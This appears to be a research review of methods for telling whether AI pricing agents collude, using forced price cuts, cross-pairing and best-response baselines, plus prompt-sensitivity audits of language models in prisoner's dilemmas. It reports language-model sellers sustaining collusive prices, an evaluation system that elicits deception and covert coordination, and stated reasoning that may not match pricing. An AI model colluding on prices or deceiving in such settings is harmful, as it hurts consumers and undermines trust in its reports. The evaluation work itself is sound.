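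Economists define collusion by what would happen after a price cut, not by the price. Two sellers might both charge 1.92 because a cut would bring retaliation, or because they misread the market and never tried a lower price. The price records would look the same in both cases, just as always cooperating (ALLC) and tit-for-tat produce the same log until the opponent defects.

### Forcing one price

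To tell these cases apart, an experimenter can let two agents play until prices settle, override one agent's price for a single period, and then let both continue. Economists call the resulting price path an impulse response. The best-known use of this test is in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello, 2020), which applied it to simple learning algorithms.

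After a forced deviation, the overridden seller makes its own decisions again from the next period, unlike a rival scripted throughout, such as the one-time defector that GPT-4 faced in the prisoner's dilemma. Only the other seller's first reply is therefore purely a reaction to the forced price, since later prices depend on both agents. The advantage is that the test starts from a situation the agents created themselves, such as 200 periods of high prices, which a scripted rival might never produce. However, the experimenter can't calculate the best possible score without also holding the other agent's rule fixed.

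Prices also drift on their own, so the test needs a comparison. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, copy a running market, force a price in the copy, and let both versions continue with the same random seeds. Suppose both sellers charge 1.81 and one is forced down to 1.63 in the copy. If the rival then charges 1.81 in the original and 1.63 in the copy, it has matched the full cut, and its response is 1.

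A response above zero isn't necessarily punishment, because a seller's most profitable price falls when its rival's does. A seller that wants only the highest profit now, and assumes that its rival will repeat its last price, would charge about 1.62 after a rival's price of 1.81 and about 1.54 after a price of 1.63. It therefore follows about 43% of the cut (a response of 0.43). Tran and Yu put this baseline at 0.29 to 0.44, depending on the prices and the size of the cut. They call a response enforcement only if it exceeds the baseline and the cut is unprofitable.

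### Two prompts and the fear of price wars

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024; last revised August 2026) reports 300-period games in which GPT-4 controlled both sellers, with 21 games for each of two prompts. Each agent saw the last 100 periods and its own notes from the previous period, but not the demand formula. Both prompts asked for the highest long-run profit. The first added a warning against actions that undermine profitability. The second added an invitation to try risky or aggressive prices and a reminder that charging less than the competitor usually sells more.

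Prices ended above the competitive level with both prompts. They averaged 1.69 over the last 50 periods with the second prompt. With the first, they were significantly higher and sometimes exceeded the monopoly price. When Fish and colleagues repeated the first prompt with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, prices still averaged 1.79.

To look for punishment, they used periods 101 to 300 to estimate how each price depended on the seller's and the competitor's previous prices. Garra (2026) repeated the analysis with DeepSeek-V3.1 in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*. The last column of the table gives the total response, over all later periods, to a one-period change in the competitor's price, assuming the competitor then returns to its old price.

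| Model and prompt | Competitor's previous price | Own previous price | Total response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first prompt | 0.103 | 0.484 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4, second prompt | 0.022 | 0.280 | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first prompt | 0.077 | 0.919 | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second prompt | 0.165 | 0.829 | 0.96 |

With the first prompt, a 10-cent price cut by GPT-4's competitor was associated with GPT-4 charging about 1 cent less in the next period. The effect then roughly halved each period, to 0.5 cents and 0.24 cents. Fish and colleagues interpret this as a system of rewards and punishments, which is steeper and lasts longer under the prompt that produced higher prices.

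The estimates are small for a punishment. Even the top of the 95% confidence interval for the first prompt, about 0.19, is below the response of a seller that only maximises its current profit. This doesn't rule out punishment, because the regression covers only ordinary play, where most price changes are small. An agent might ignore those changes and still retaliate against a large cut that no seller happened to make.

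Garra's results also weaken the link between retaliation and high prices. The first prompt again led to higher prices, while the average price with the second was below the competitive level. But DeepSeek's immediate response was larger with the second prompt, and its total response was almost the same with both. Garra cautions that these agents settled early, so the regression may mostly describe prices that were hardly changing.

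Fish and colleagues' other evidence comes from the agents' written plans. Of 88,419 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. About 60% of the 221 came from the first prompt. To test whether such sentences affected prices, they went back to early periods of finished games, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its other notes, and asked it for a price again. The price rose by an average of 0.039, and it fell by 0.038 when they used sentences about undercutting instead. They erased the notes in both cases, so the erasure can't explain the difference.

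The experiment shows that writing about price wars influences an agent's prices, but an agent can fear a price war that its rival would never start. In Tran and Yu's tests, most agents that wrote about price wars never waged one. An agent's written reasoning may also be an unreliable guide to how it sets prices. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, found across nine language models that collusive pricing and the faithfulness of the stated reasoning were not associated.

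Fish and colleagues' evidence for punishment comes from a regression on prices that the agents chose in ordinary play and from an intervention that changes the agent's notes, so none of it relies on a forced price.

### An audit of 1,024 pairs of learning algorithms

Researchers have run much larger tests with forced prices on Q-learning sellers, which are not language models. In the usual version, a seller chooses among 15 prices. It keeps a table that estimates the long-run value of each price after each of the 225 possible pairs of previous prices. During training, it usually picks the price with the highest estimated value, sometimes tries one at random, and updates the table. The random choices become rarer until they stop.

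Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs and then froze their tables. On a scale from 0 at the competitive price to 1 at the monopoly price, the pairs averaged 0.67. A forced one-period price cut reproduced Calvano and colleagues' result. The rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, by an average of 0.30, and both prices returned to their earlier pattern in 1,006. The cut reduced profit in 92% of pairs. On average, it gained 3.5 at first and lost 20.8 afterwards, in the units of the profit table.

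Calvano and colleagues had interpreted a rival's price cut after a forced price cut as learned punishment. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level, and the rival again cut its price, from about 1.78 to 1.51. This happened in 960 pairs. A price rise sends customers to the rival, so a rule meant only to deter undercutting would not call for a price cut in response.

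The return to high prices is also weak evidence of a strategy. When both tables are frozen, the next prices depend only on the last ones, so play must eventually repeat. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, only one repeating pattern exists and play reaches it from every starting point, so prices had to recover from any shock. Even pairs with randomly filled tables returned to their earlier prices after 70% of shocks, compared with 99% for trained pairs, though the random pairs took almost three times as long.

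Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then matched the frozen sellers with nine scripted opponents, and the sellers' average on the price scale fell to 0.155. Against a script that always charges the monopoly price, the average was only 0.22, or a price of about 1.57, although the most profitable reply is about 1.66. Against a version of GRIM that punishes with the competitive price, 77% of sellers undercut the script within four periods and lost its cooperation.

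These scores show that the tables contain no general rule for dealing with other opponents. But the sellers had trained with a single partner and couldn't learn during the test, so Q-learning may still be able to produce such a rule. Tran and Yu report that when a rival persistently undercuts them, Q-learning sellers do learn to deter it with a price war, though slowly.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also used the frozen tables to calculate each seller's best response to its own training partner. This response would have raised the seller's profit by 17.5% on average. It can include repeated price cuts timed to the partner's reactions, so it may be profitable even though a single cut followed by a return to the old behaviour is not. In five pairs that trained until their choices stopped changing, as in the original study, the average gain was still 10.4%.

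The partner's reaction therefore protects high prices against the simplest kind of cheating, but not against the most profitable way to cheat. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the prices last because the sellers never try the profitable deviations. Tran and Yu also tested Q-learning sellers and classify them as punishing, since rivals cut their own prices by 1.3 times the forced cut and the forced cut lost money. The two studies largely agree about what happens after a one-period cut, but they disagree about whether it is enough to count as punishment, because Tran and Yu count any reaction that makes the tested cut unprofitable, whatever rule produced it.

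The weaknesses of Q-learning may not extend to every pricing algorithm. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) studied soft actor-critic sellers, a different kind of learner that can set any price instead of choosing from a grid. In 36% of simulations, the sellers learned punishments that made one-period deviations unprofitable.

### Price rises and unfamiliar partners

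A forced price rise helps because rules that look similar after a cut can differ after a rise. In the table, the rival has been charging 1.80 and moves to 1.62 or 1.98 for one period.

| Seller's rule | Next price after the cut | Next price after the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Always charge 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| Maximise current profit | 1.54 instead of 1.61 | 1.68 instead of 1.61 |
| Copy the rival's last price | 1.62 | 1.98 |
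| Charge the competitive price after an undercut | 1.47 | 1.80 |
| Charge the competitive price after any change | 1.47 | 1.47 |

Price cuts alone can't distinguish the last two rules. The typical Q-learning pair resembled the last one, which has two possible explanations. The seller may enforce an agreed price by punishing every departure from it, as theories of collusion allow. Or the shock may have moved the seller into a part of its Q-table that training rarely reached, where the values mean little.

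Cross-pairing helps distinguish these explanations. The experimenter pairs sellers from separate training runs and repeats the test without further learning. A seller with a general rule against undercutting should apply it to an unfamiliar partner too. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did this 2,000 times, the average on the price scale fell from 0.67 to 0.13. It fell just as far when the sellers came from pairs that had settled on the same price, so a mismatch in their usual prices doesn't explain the drop.

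Sellers that fail the cross-pairing test may still have deterred cheating in their original pair. Two sellers could have a convention that makes cheating unprofitable between them but that other sellers don't recognise. Cross-pairing shows whether a seller behaves the same way with new partners, while the best-response calculation shows whether cheating would be profitable within the original pair.

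### Forced cuts with language-model sellers

Tran and Yu's study is the closest to a controlled test on language models. They compared responses with the best-response baseline and also tested agents they had told to punish. When Qwen3-8B was told to hold the monopoly price and retaliate, it answered a rival's price cut with a cut 1.72 times as large, so the method could detect punishment. They also multiplied all prices by ten, which shouldn't change a strategy but moved Qwen3-8B's ordinary prices from far above the monopoly level to about that level. A habit tied to the numbers in the prompt explains this better than collusion does.

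The table shows some of Tran and Yu's pricing agents, with profit scaled from 0 (competitive) to 1 (monopoly). The first three are copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, which they trained by reinforcement learning against different rivals. They then paired each trained agent with a copy of itself.

| Agent | Profit scale | Response to a cut | Does a one-period cut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against copies of itself | 0.10 | 0.00 | Unclear |
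| Trained against tit-for-tat | 0.96 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Trained against a seller that undercuts | 0.96 | 1.00 | No |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | −0.21 | 0.09 | Yes |
| gpt-oss-20b, Fish and colleagues' set-up | 0.18 | 0.23 | Unclear |
| GPT-5.2, Fish and colleagues' set-up | 0.27 | 1.01 | Unclear |

The second and third agents earned the same profits, but only the third defended them against a rival's price cut. The second agent, trained against tit-for-tat, had learned that its own cuts would be costly but had no reason to learn how to respond to a rival's. An experimenter who looked only at prices and profits would have called both pairs cartels. The third result is fragile, since only four of nine training runs produced an agent that enforced high prices against a 10% cut.

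Tran and Yu classify only one of nine prompted pricing agents, GPT-5.2, as punishing. Its average response was well above the baseline, but only two of its eight sessions reached a cartel-like outcome. With OpenAI's service, unchanged copies of a market produced the same answer in only 23% to 45% of calls, which makes the estimates noisier.

A seller that copies its rival's last price would also give a response of 1.01. Tran and Yu accept copying as enforcement because it can make a cut unprofitable. But the deviations in their pricing test are all cuts, so the result doesn't show whether GPT-5.2 would also have followed a rise. An experimenter could adapt cross-pairing to prompted models by swapping sellers between two running markets with similar prices. Each seller's log would still contain its history with its old rival, so the experimenter would have to decide how much of it to keep.

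Retaliation seems to be rare in some high-priced markets. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) studied markets with four sellers, using the cheapest models from four developers with little or no reasoning. Markets of only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reached 72% of the monopoly gain in profit. But in settled markets that mixed it with other models, Gemini cut its price after only about one in five new undercuts, and its rivals earned more by pricing a few cents below it. The models chose these prices themselves, so the results are weaker evidence than responses to forced cuts, but they suggest that a model can keep prices high even if it rarely retaliates.

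### A random seller and a frozen algorithm

An experimenter can also keep one rival under a fixed rule for the whole game. Garra added a third seller that drew a random price around 1.47 each period. With the first prompt, DeepSeek's average price fell from 1.73 to 1.33, and with the second, from 1.40 to 1.29. Both lower averages were below the new equilibrium price of about 1.38. The third seller ignored the others' prices, so a low price couldn't pressure it to change its own. But the two language models were still reacting to each other, and an extra competitor lowers prices even without any change in strategy.

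Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, used a more complicated fixed rival. They trained pairs of Q-learning sellers, froze one, and matched it with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B for up to 1,000 periods. In a second condition, the Q-learning seller kept learning. They ran each condition ten times and counted prices as settled if they stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods.

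| Rival of the language model | Did prices settle? | Reported price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another copy of the model | In every run | 1.80 | 22% |
| Q-learning seller, still learning | Never | 1.58 | 8% |
| Q-learning seller, frozen | Never | 1.51 | 2% |

The contrast is smaller than it looks because, for runs that never settled, Keppo and colleagues report the lower of the two prices in the last period, while the 1.80 is an average of both sellers' prices. In one game against the frozen seller, the language model held its price at 1.59, and its written explanation gave encouraging cooperation as the aim. When the rival's price was 1.51, the model lowered its own to 1.51. The most profitable reply to 1.51 is about 1.49, so profit could explain the cut without any aim to punish the rival.

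Keppo and colleagues attribute the failure to incompatible algorithms, because the Q-learning seller can't interpret the other seller's attempts to cooperate. The audit by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggests a simpler reason. Frozen Q-learning sellers priced low against nearly every rival they hadn't trained with, including scripts that would have cooperated. Keppo and colleagues' Q-learning sellers may also have explored very little, since the schedule they report allows each one only about 250 random choices. A language model could have played well against such a rival and still ended with low prices.

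Their experiments measure outcomes and were not designed to show how the agents sustain high prices. But a frozen Q-learning seller is a scripted opponent with a known table, so the oracle baseline can be calculated. Comparing the language model's profit with that baseline would show whether the model missed a way to keep prices high or did about as well as the frozen seller allowed.

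## The same probes under other prompts, memories and degrees of realism

Tran and Yu multiplied every price in the market by ten, which changed how Qwen3-8B set its prices even though the strategic problem was the same. Changes like this help show how much of a measured response comes from the model and how much from the set-up. Retaliation is a fair description of a model that retaliates however the prompt is worded, but if it retaliates under only one wording, the result describes the model with that prompt.

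### One persona in three layouts

Ye, Cao and colleagues ran an audit of this kind in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (May 2026) and extended it in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (October 2026). The second paper uses the same design, so it is a fuller analysis rather than an independent replication.

Ye and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, all of which now have successors. Each model played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 against TFT, RANDOM, ALLC, ALLD or a copy of itself. There were 30 games per condition. The prompt told the model to act as a strategic player who maximises long-term payoff, looks for patterns to exploit and stays competitive. The researchers wrote this persona as prose, as a bulleted list and as a two-column table.

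Against ALLC, GPT-5.2 must have defected in every round with the table and cooperated in every round with the prose. Ye and colleagues found that it earned 2.00 points more per round with the table, which is the largest difference possible when each round pays 5 points for defecting and 3 for cooperating. The next table gives the cooperation rates implied by the payoffs against ALLC, and those from games between two copies of the same model.

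| Layout of GPT-5.2's persona | Cooperation with ALLC | Cooperation with a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | 100% | 98% |
| Bulleted list | 73% | 23% |
| Table | 0% | 97% |

GPT-5.2's regret against ALLC was thus 20 points with the prose, about 15 with the list and 0 with the table. An experimenter who used only the prose would have reported that GPT-5.2 never exploits an unconditional cooperator, even in the last round, and might have attributed this to caution or kindness. In de Melo and colleagues' experiment, however, the same model always defected in the last round against a generous script.

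The layouts also differ in wording. The prose mentions "staying competitive" at the end of a sentence, while the list and the table make "Stay strategic and competitive" a separate instruction. This can't explain GPT-5.2's results, which differ by 74 percentage points between the list and the table in games between copies, even though those two layouts have nearly the same wording. It could explain Gemini's results, which shifted equally with the list and the table.

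The next table shows how many percentage points cooperation moved from its level with the prose. The figures for scripts are the average absolute shift across all four.

| Model | List, against scripts | List, against a copy | Table, against scripts | Table, against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27 | 75 | 59 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32 | 78 | 43 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 | 36 | 7 | 36 |
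| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10 | 1 | 6 | 8 |

Claude Haiku 4.5's shift of 78 points is larger than the spread of cooperation rates among Affonso's 25 models, so such profiles may not be stable under another prompt. DeepSeek hardly changed, so sensitivity in one model is weak evidence of sensitivity in another.

No script can have shown a larger shift than ALLC did with GPT-5.2. If the October average of 59 includes a score of 100 for ALLC, the other three scripts averaged about 45. ALLD leaves the least room for a shift, because a model that adapts to constant defection rarely cooperates under any layout.

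### Why a small change can grow between two agents

With the list, three of the four models shifted much more against a copy of themselves than against scripted opponents, which Ye and colleagues call amplification. A small change in the agent's rule can produce this effect, because both players receive the new persona and each reacts to the other.

Suppose a new layout changes only the agent's first move, from cooperation to defection, and the agent otherwise copies its opponent's last move. Against ALLC, ALLD or RANDOM, it cooperates in one fewer round out of ten. Against TFT, the opening defection makes both players alternate between defection and cooperation, so the agent cooperates in five fewer rounds. Its cooperation rate falls by an average of 20 percentage points across the four scripts. When two such agents play each other, both defect first and neither ever cooperates, so the rate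 falls by 100 points.

If the new layout only made an opening defection more likely, both shifts would shrink in proportion and keep the ratio of five to one. Gemini's shifts of 36 and 7 points are close to this ratio. Other changes could produce the same figures, but a scripted opponent makes it easier to see how small the original change may have been.

### What the agent knows about its opponent

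GPT-5.2 defected throughout against ALLC with the table and cooperated almost throughout with a copy. Feedback between the players can't explain this difference, because it was already present in the first round, when the log was still empty. With the table, the model defected in the first round of all 30 games against ALLC. In games between copies, defections made up 3% of moves, or 0.3 per player in each game. Even if all of them had come in the first round, the model would still have opened with cooperation 70% of the time.

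Differences in the prompts could explain this. In games against scripts, the model read that its opponent "follows a fixed external policy, unknown to you". In games between copies, it read that the other agent was "another model-driven player with the same prompt framing". The second prompt also labeled the model Agent A or Agent B and replaced "opponent" with "other agent". These were the only differences before the first move, so at least one of them must have changed GPT-5.2's play.

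Factors other than a preference for cooperating with models over programs could explain the result. A model might take "fixed" to mean that its own moves can't influence the opponent, which would make defection the best choice from the start. A model told that its partner has the same prompt has reason to expect that both will choose the same move, which favours cooperation. The description also isn't the only influence on cooperation, since GPT-5.2 with the prose persona cooperated in every round with an opponent described as having a fixed policy.

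These prompts also complicate the October paper's comparison between scripts and copies, because the opponent's description changes along with its behaviour. Experimenters could avoid this by describing every opponent in the same words.

Two earlier studies showed that a description of the opponent can change play. Forgeot d'Arc and colleagues presented hide-and-seek programs as slot machines, and Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 that its opponent might make mistakes. Neither result shows how a language model responds to the words "program", "person" and "language model" themselves.

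A direct test would keep one script, such as TFT, and change a single sentence of the prompt. The sentence could describe the opponent as a computer program, a person, another language model or a copy of the tested agent, and one version of the prompt would omit the sentence. First moves would give the cleanest comparison, because the opponent hasn't yet influenced the game. The experimenter should also state in each description whether the opponent reacts to the agent's moves. Otherwise the agent may act on an assumption about whether programs react, and the experimenter will mistake that for an attitude towards programs.

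### Instructions and the form of the log

Ye and colleagues also kept the prose persona but rewrote the instructions. In a moralised version, they named the moves "cooperate fairly" and "exploit". In a risk version, they described cooperation as "safer but vulnerable" and defection as "riskier", although cooperating can score as low as 0 points and defecting never scores below 1. Only the standard version mentioned the prisoner's dilemma by name.

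When models played copies of themselves, GPT-5.2 cooperated 19 percentage points more in the moralised version than in the standard one. The largest difference between any two versions was 3 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 9 for both Gemini and DeepSeek, though Gemini's wasn't statistically significant. Differences were sometimes larger against scripts. For example, GPT-5.2's cooperation differed between the moralised and risk versions by an average of 24 points against scripts and by 15 against a copy.

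The same figures imply another shift, which wasn't one of the planned comparisons. In the persona experiment, GPT-5.2 with the prose persona cooperated with its copy in 98% of rounds. In the instruction experiment, its rate under the standard instructions can't have been above 81%, because it rose by 19 points from there. The likely reason is that the standard instructions were worded differently in the two experiments. One version asks the model to "choose a reasonable action", and the other says the goal is to maximise total points. Two researchers could both describe their prompt as "a standard prisoner's dilemma with a strategic persona" and get these different rates.

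The format of the log mattered less. The experimenters showed past moves as a table or as sentences, with or without summary statistics. All four formats contained the same moves, unlike Fontana and colleagues' shortened log. In games between copies, only GPT-5.2 changed significantly, by at most 6 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 shifted by up to 11 points on average against scripts, but by only 2 against a copy. When two copies nearly always cooperate, the log shows the same pattern in any format, while logs of games against scripts include defections that the model has to interpret.

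### Other names and other payoffs

A model may recognise the prisoner's dilemma and play as its training text recommends, without examining the payoffs it is given. *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, March 2026) tested this with Claude 3.5, 3.7 and 4 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large, which date from 2024 and 2025. Most conditions had five games of 16 rounds. The payoffs were 6 for defecting against a cooperator, 4 each for mutual cooperation, 2 each for mutual defection and 1 for cooperating with a defector.

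In one variant, the experimenters kept these payoffs and renamed the moves "stag" and "hare". The names come from the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but either can catch a hare alone. In another variant, they used the payoffs of the stag hunt itself, where cooperating with a cooperator gives a higher payoff than defecting against one, so each player does best by matching the other's choice.

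New names alone had little effect on the stronger models, but Mistral Large became less consistent and slower to adapt. Many models cooperated more with the stag hunt's payoffs, as they should if they are responding to the payoffs. Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 were more cautious and often missed the higher payoff. Georgousis and colleagues conclude that the models have partial strategic competence that breaks down when the familiar structure changes.

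The choice of scripts weakens this evidence. One of the four scripts always defects, and another alternates between the two moves. The other two play the best reply to the agent's last move or to its most frequent one, which in the prisoner's dilemma is always defection. Constant defection is the best response to all four, so a model that had memorised "defect in the prisoner's dilemma" would score perfectly without using the payoffs.

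Georgousis and colleagues call the script that plays the best reply to the last move "TFT", but it behaves like ALLD here. Under the stag hunt's payoffs, the best reply to a move is the same move, so the script does copy the last move. Changing the payoffs therefore also changed the opponent, and a model might have cooperated more because this opponent began to reward cooperation.

Against the alternating script, too, the models fell short of the perfect score that would suggest a memorised rule. Defecting in every round earns 64 points, and the models typically earned from the mid-50s to the low 60s. They cooperated in 30% to 50% of rounds, although defecting always scored higher. Georgousis and colleagues describe this as exploration followed by sustained defection, but that much cooperation over 16 rounds leaves little time for sustained defection.

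Rock-paper-scissors allowed a sharper test because the familiar names could mislead a model. In one variant, scissors beat rock and rock beat paper, so a model that expected rock and relied on its memory of the usual rules would throw paper and lose. Claude 3.7 and 4 Sonnet stayed fairly stable, while Mistral Large and, to a lesser extent, DeepSeek R1 became slower and more erratic.

In another variant, a win by paper over rock counted three times as much as any other win, which changes the equilibrium to 20% rock, 20% paper and 60% scissors. Many models still played each move about a third of the time. An opponent who noticed could always throw paper, winning 3 points a third of the time and losing 1 point a third of the time, for an average gain of two thirds of a point per round. These models might have recalled the answer to the ordinary game, or noticed the new payoffs but failed to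 work out the new mixture.

### Replies that the software can't read

When a model's reply doesn't contain a valid move, Ye and colleagues' software prompts it once more, then records a defection if the second reply is also invalid. They chose this rule to avoid dropping whole games, but it lowers the measured cooperation rate. If an agent cooperates in every valid reply but 5% of its moves are still invalid after the retry, its measured rate is 95% even before the opponent reacts to the recorded defections.

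A reactive opponent makes the bias larger. Suppose an agent plays tit-for-tat against TFT and its third reply is unreadable. The software enters a defection, and the two players then alternate defections until the game ends. That one unreadable reply lowers the cooperation rate from 100% to 60%. Against ALLC and ALLD, the same rule raises the agent's score, because defection is the best move against both.

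The bias matters most when the condition under study also affects how often replies fail. A persona written as a table might lead a model to answer in a table instead of the required format, and the experimenter would see a less cooperative agent. Unreadable replies alone are very unlikely to explain GPT-5.2's 0% cooperation with ALLC, because with the same persona it gave readable, cooperative replies in 97% of rounds against a copy of itself. For the list, the published rates show only that at most 27% of its replies to ALLC were unreadable.

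Invalid replies were rare in Georgousis and colleagues' experiments. The worst model, DeepSeek R1, gave 99.1% valid replies, and at that rate about one ten-round game in twelve would contain an invalid one. But rare failures can still cluster. Mistral Large averaged 18.6 points against the constant defector in one condition, with a spread of 10.6. If that is a standard deviation, it's too wide for scores that can only run from 16 to 32. Some games probably lost points to invalid replies, so some of what looks like poor strategy may be formatting errors.

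Experimenters can replace an unreadable reply with a random move, as Xie and colleagues did, but the rest of the game then depends on a move the agent never chose. It is safer to report the number of unreadable replies in each condition and repeat the analysis without the affected games. If dropping those games changes the result, the unreadable replies need their own explanation.

### Scripts that people find realistic

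A script that only cooperates or defects doesn't have to hold a conversation, but in games with messages a fixed program can sound wooden, and the agent may treat it differently from the opponents it would meet in use. In *Fig*, Gu, Wang and Ouporov (2026) describe a system that alters existing games or writes new ones to give the tested agent an opportunity for a behaviour the experimenter names, such as betrayal or deception. Much of this work consists of writing opponents, so the system has to deal with the same problem.

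Fig can control an opponent in three ways: a program chooses every action, a language model plays under some constraints, or a hybrid combines the two. In the hybrid, a program takes over when a set condition occurs, and a language model (Claude Haiku 4.5 in the Fig experiments) does the rest. To test for retaliation, for example, the program would defect after several rounds of cooperation, and the model would handle the conversation before and after.

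Human reviewers judged 13 of 30 episodes realistic (43%) when the opponent was fully scripted, and 29 of 30 (97%) when it was a hybrid of script and model. The samples are small, but the 95% intervals, roughly 27% to 61% and 83% to 99%, don't overlap. Since the two conditions differ in how much of the play the model controls, an opponent controlled entirely by a model would probably rate about as well, but it would leave no planned move to study. The reviewers' ratings also don't show whether the tested agents noticed the difference or played differently because of it.

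The hybrid lacks much of what makes a script useful. Tested agents no longer face the same rule, because the model's part of the opponent varies from run to run and responds to whatever the agent writes. Nobody can calculate the best response exactly, so there is no oracle baseline. Nobody can repeat the experiment once the developer withdraws the model that plays the opponent. The triggered move may also never happen. A planned betrayal, for example, has no cooperation to follow if the tested agent defects first, so the games that include the betrayal come disproportionately from more cooperative agents.

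Zhang and colleagues' negotiation benchmark gives the experimenter more control because formulas alone set the counterpart's prices. However, this design can't test whether an agent can persuade its opponent.

Gu and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 204 scenarios for six behaviours. The agents attempted the target behaviour in 45% of episodes on average, ranging from 13% for covert coordination to 80% for cooperation. The scenarios were designed to invite the behaviour, so these rates don't estimate how often it would occur elsewhere. In the 60 scenarios with a matching control, altering the situation raised attempts by 10.9 percentage points (4.2 to 18.1).

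In one example, a five-round public goods game, attempts at deceptive signalling rose from 2 of 12 episodes to 8 of 12 when the other players raised their contributions after the tested agent had made two large ones. In most scenarios, however, the system changed the rules or the instructions as well as the opponents, so the overall increase can't be attributed to the opponents alone. Agents also attempted the target behaviours somewhat more often when prompted to explore the game than when prompted to play to win.

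Richer games also give the agent more to misunderstand. In one generated game about choosing berths, the tested agent read the number of players in a berth as information about payoffs. It concluded that an ally had betrayed it, when another player had only entered the same berth. It then based its later attempts to recruit partners on that mistake. The prisoner's dilemma is less realistic, but an experimenter can check with a few questions whether the agent understands it.

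### What a report has to state

Ye and colleagues separate changes in how the prompt presents a game from changes in the game's design, such as the length of memory or the choice of model. They propose that researchers state in advance their claim and how large a shift would overturn it. By this standard, they class the claim that GPT-5.2 cooperates stably with its copy as "implementation-sensitive", because it depends on the layout of a persona, which shouldn't matter. A claim that holds under only one description of the game may still be useful if the researcher limits it to that description, since people also respond to how a game is described.

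Anyone who wants to repeat a fixed-strategy probe needs the following settings:

- the exact version of the tested model, the date of the games, the temperature and the amount of reasoning allowed
- the full text of every prompt, with its layout, including any persona
- the names of the moves and the order in which the prompt lists them, the payoffs, the number of rounds and whether the agent knows that number
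- how many past rounds the log shows, in what form, and whether it includes totals
- every word the prompt uses to describe the opponent
- the script's code, including its first move and random seeds, and for a hybrid opponent also the model, its prompt and the conditions that trigger a programmed move
- what the software does with an unreadable reply, and how often this happened in each condition
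- the number of complete games and the results against each script separately
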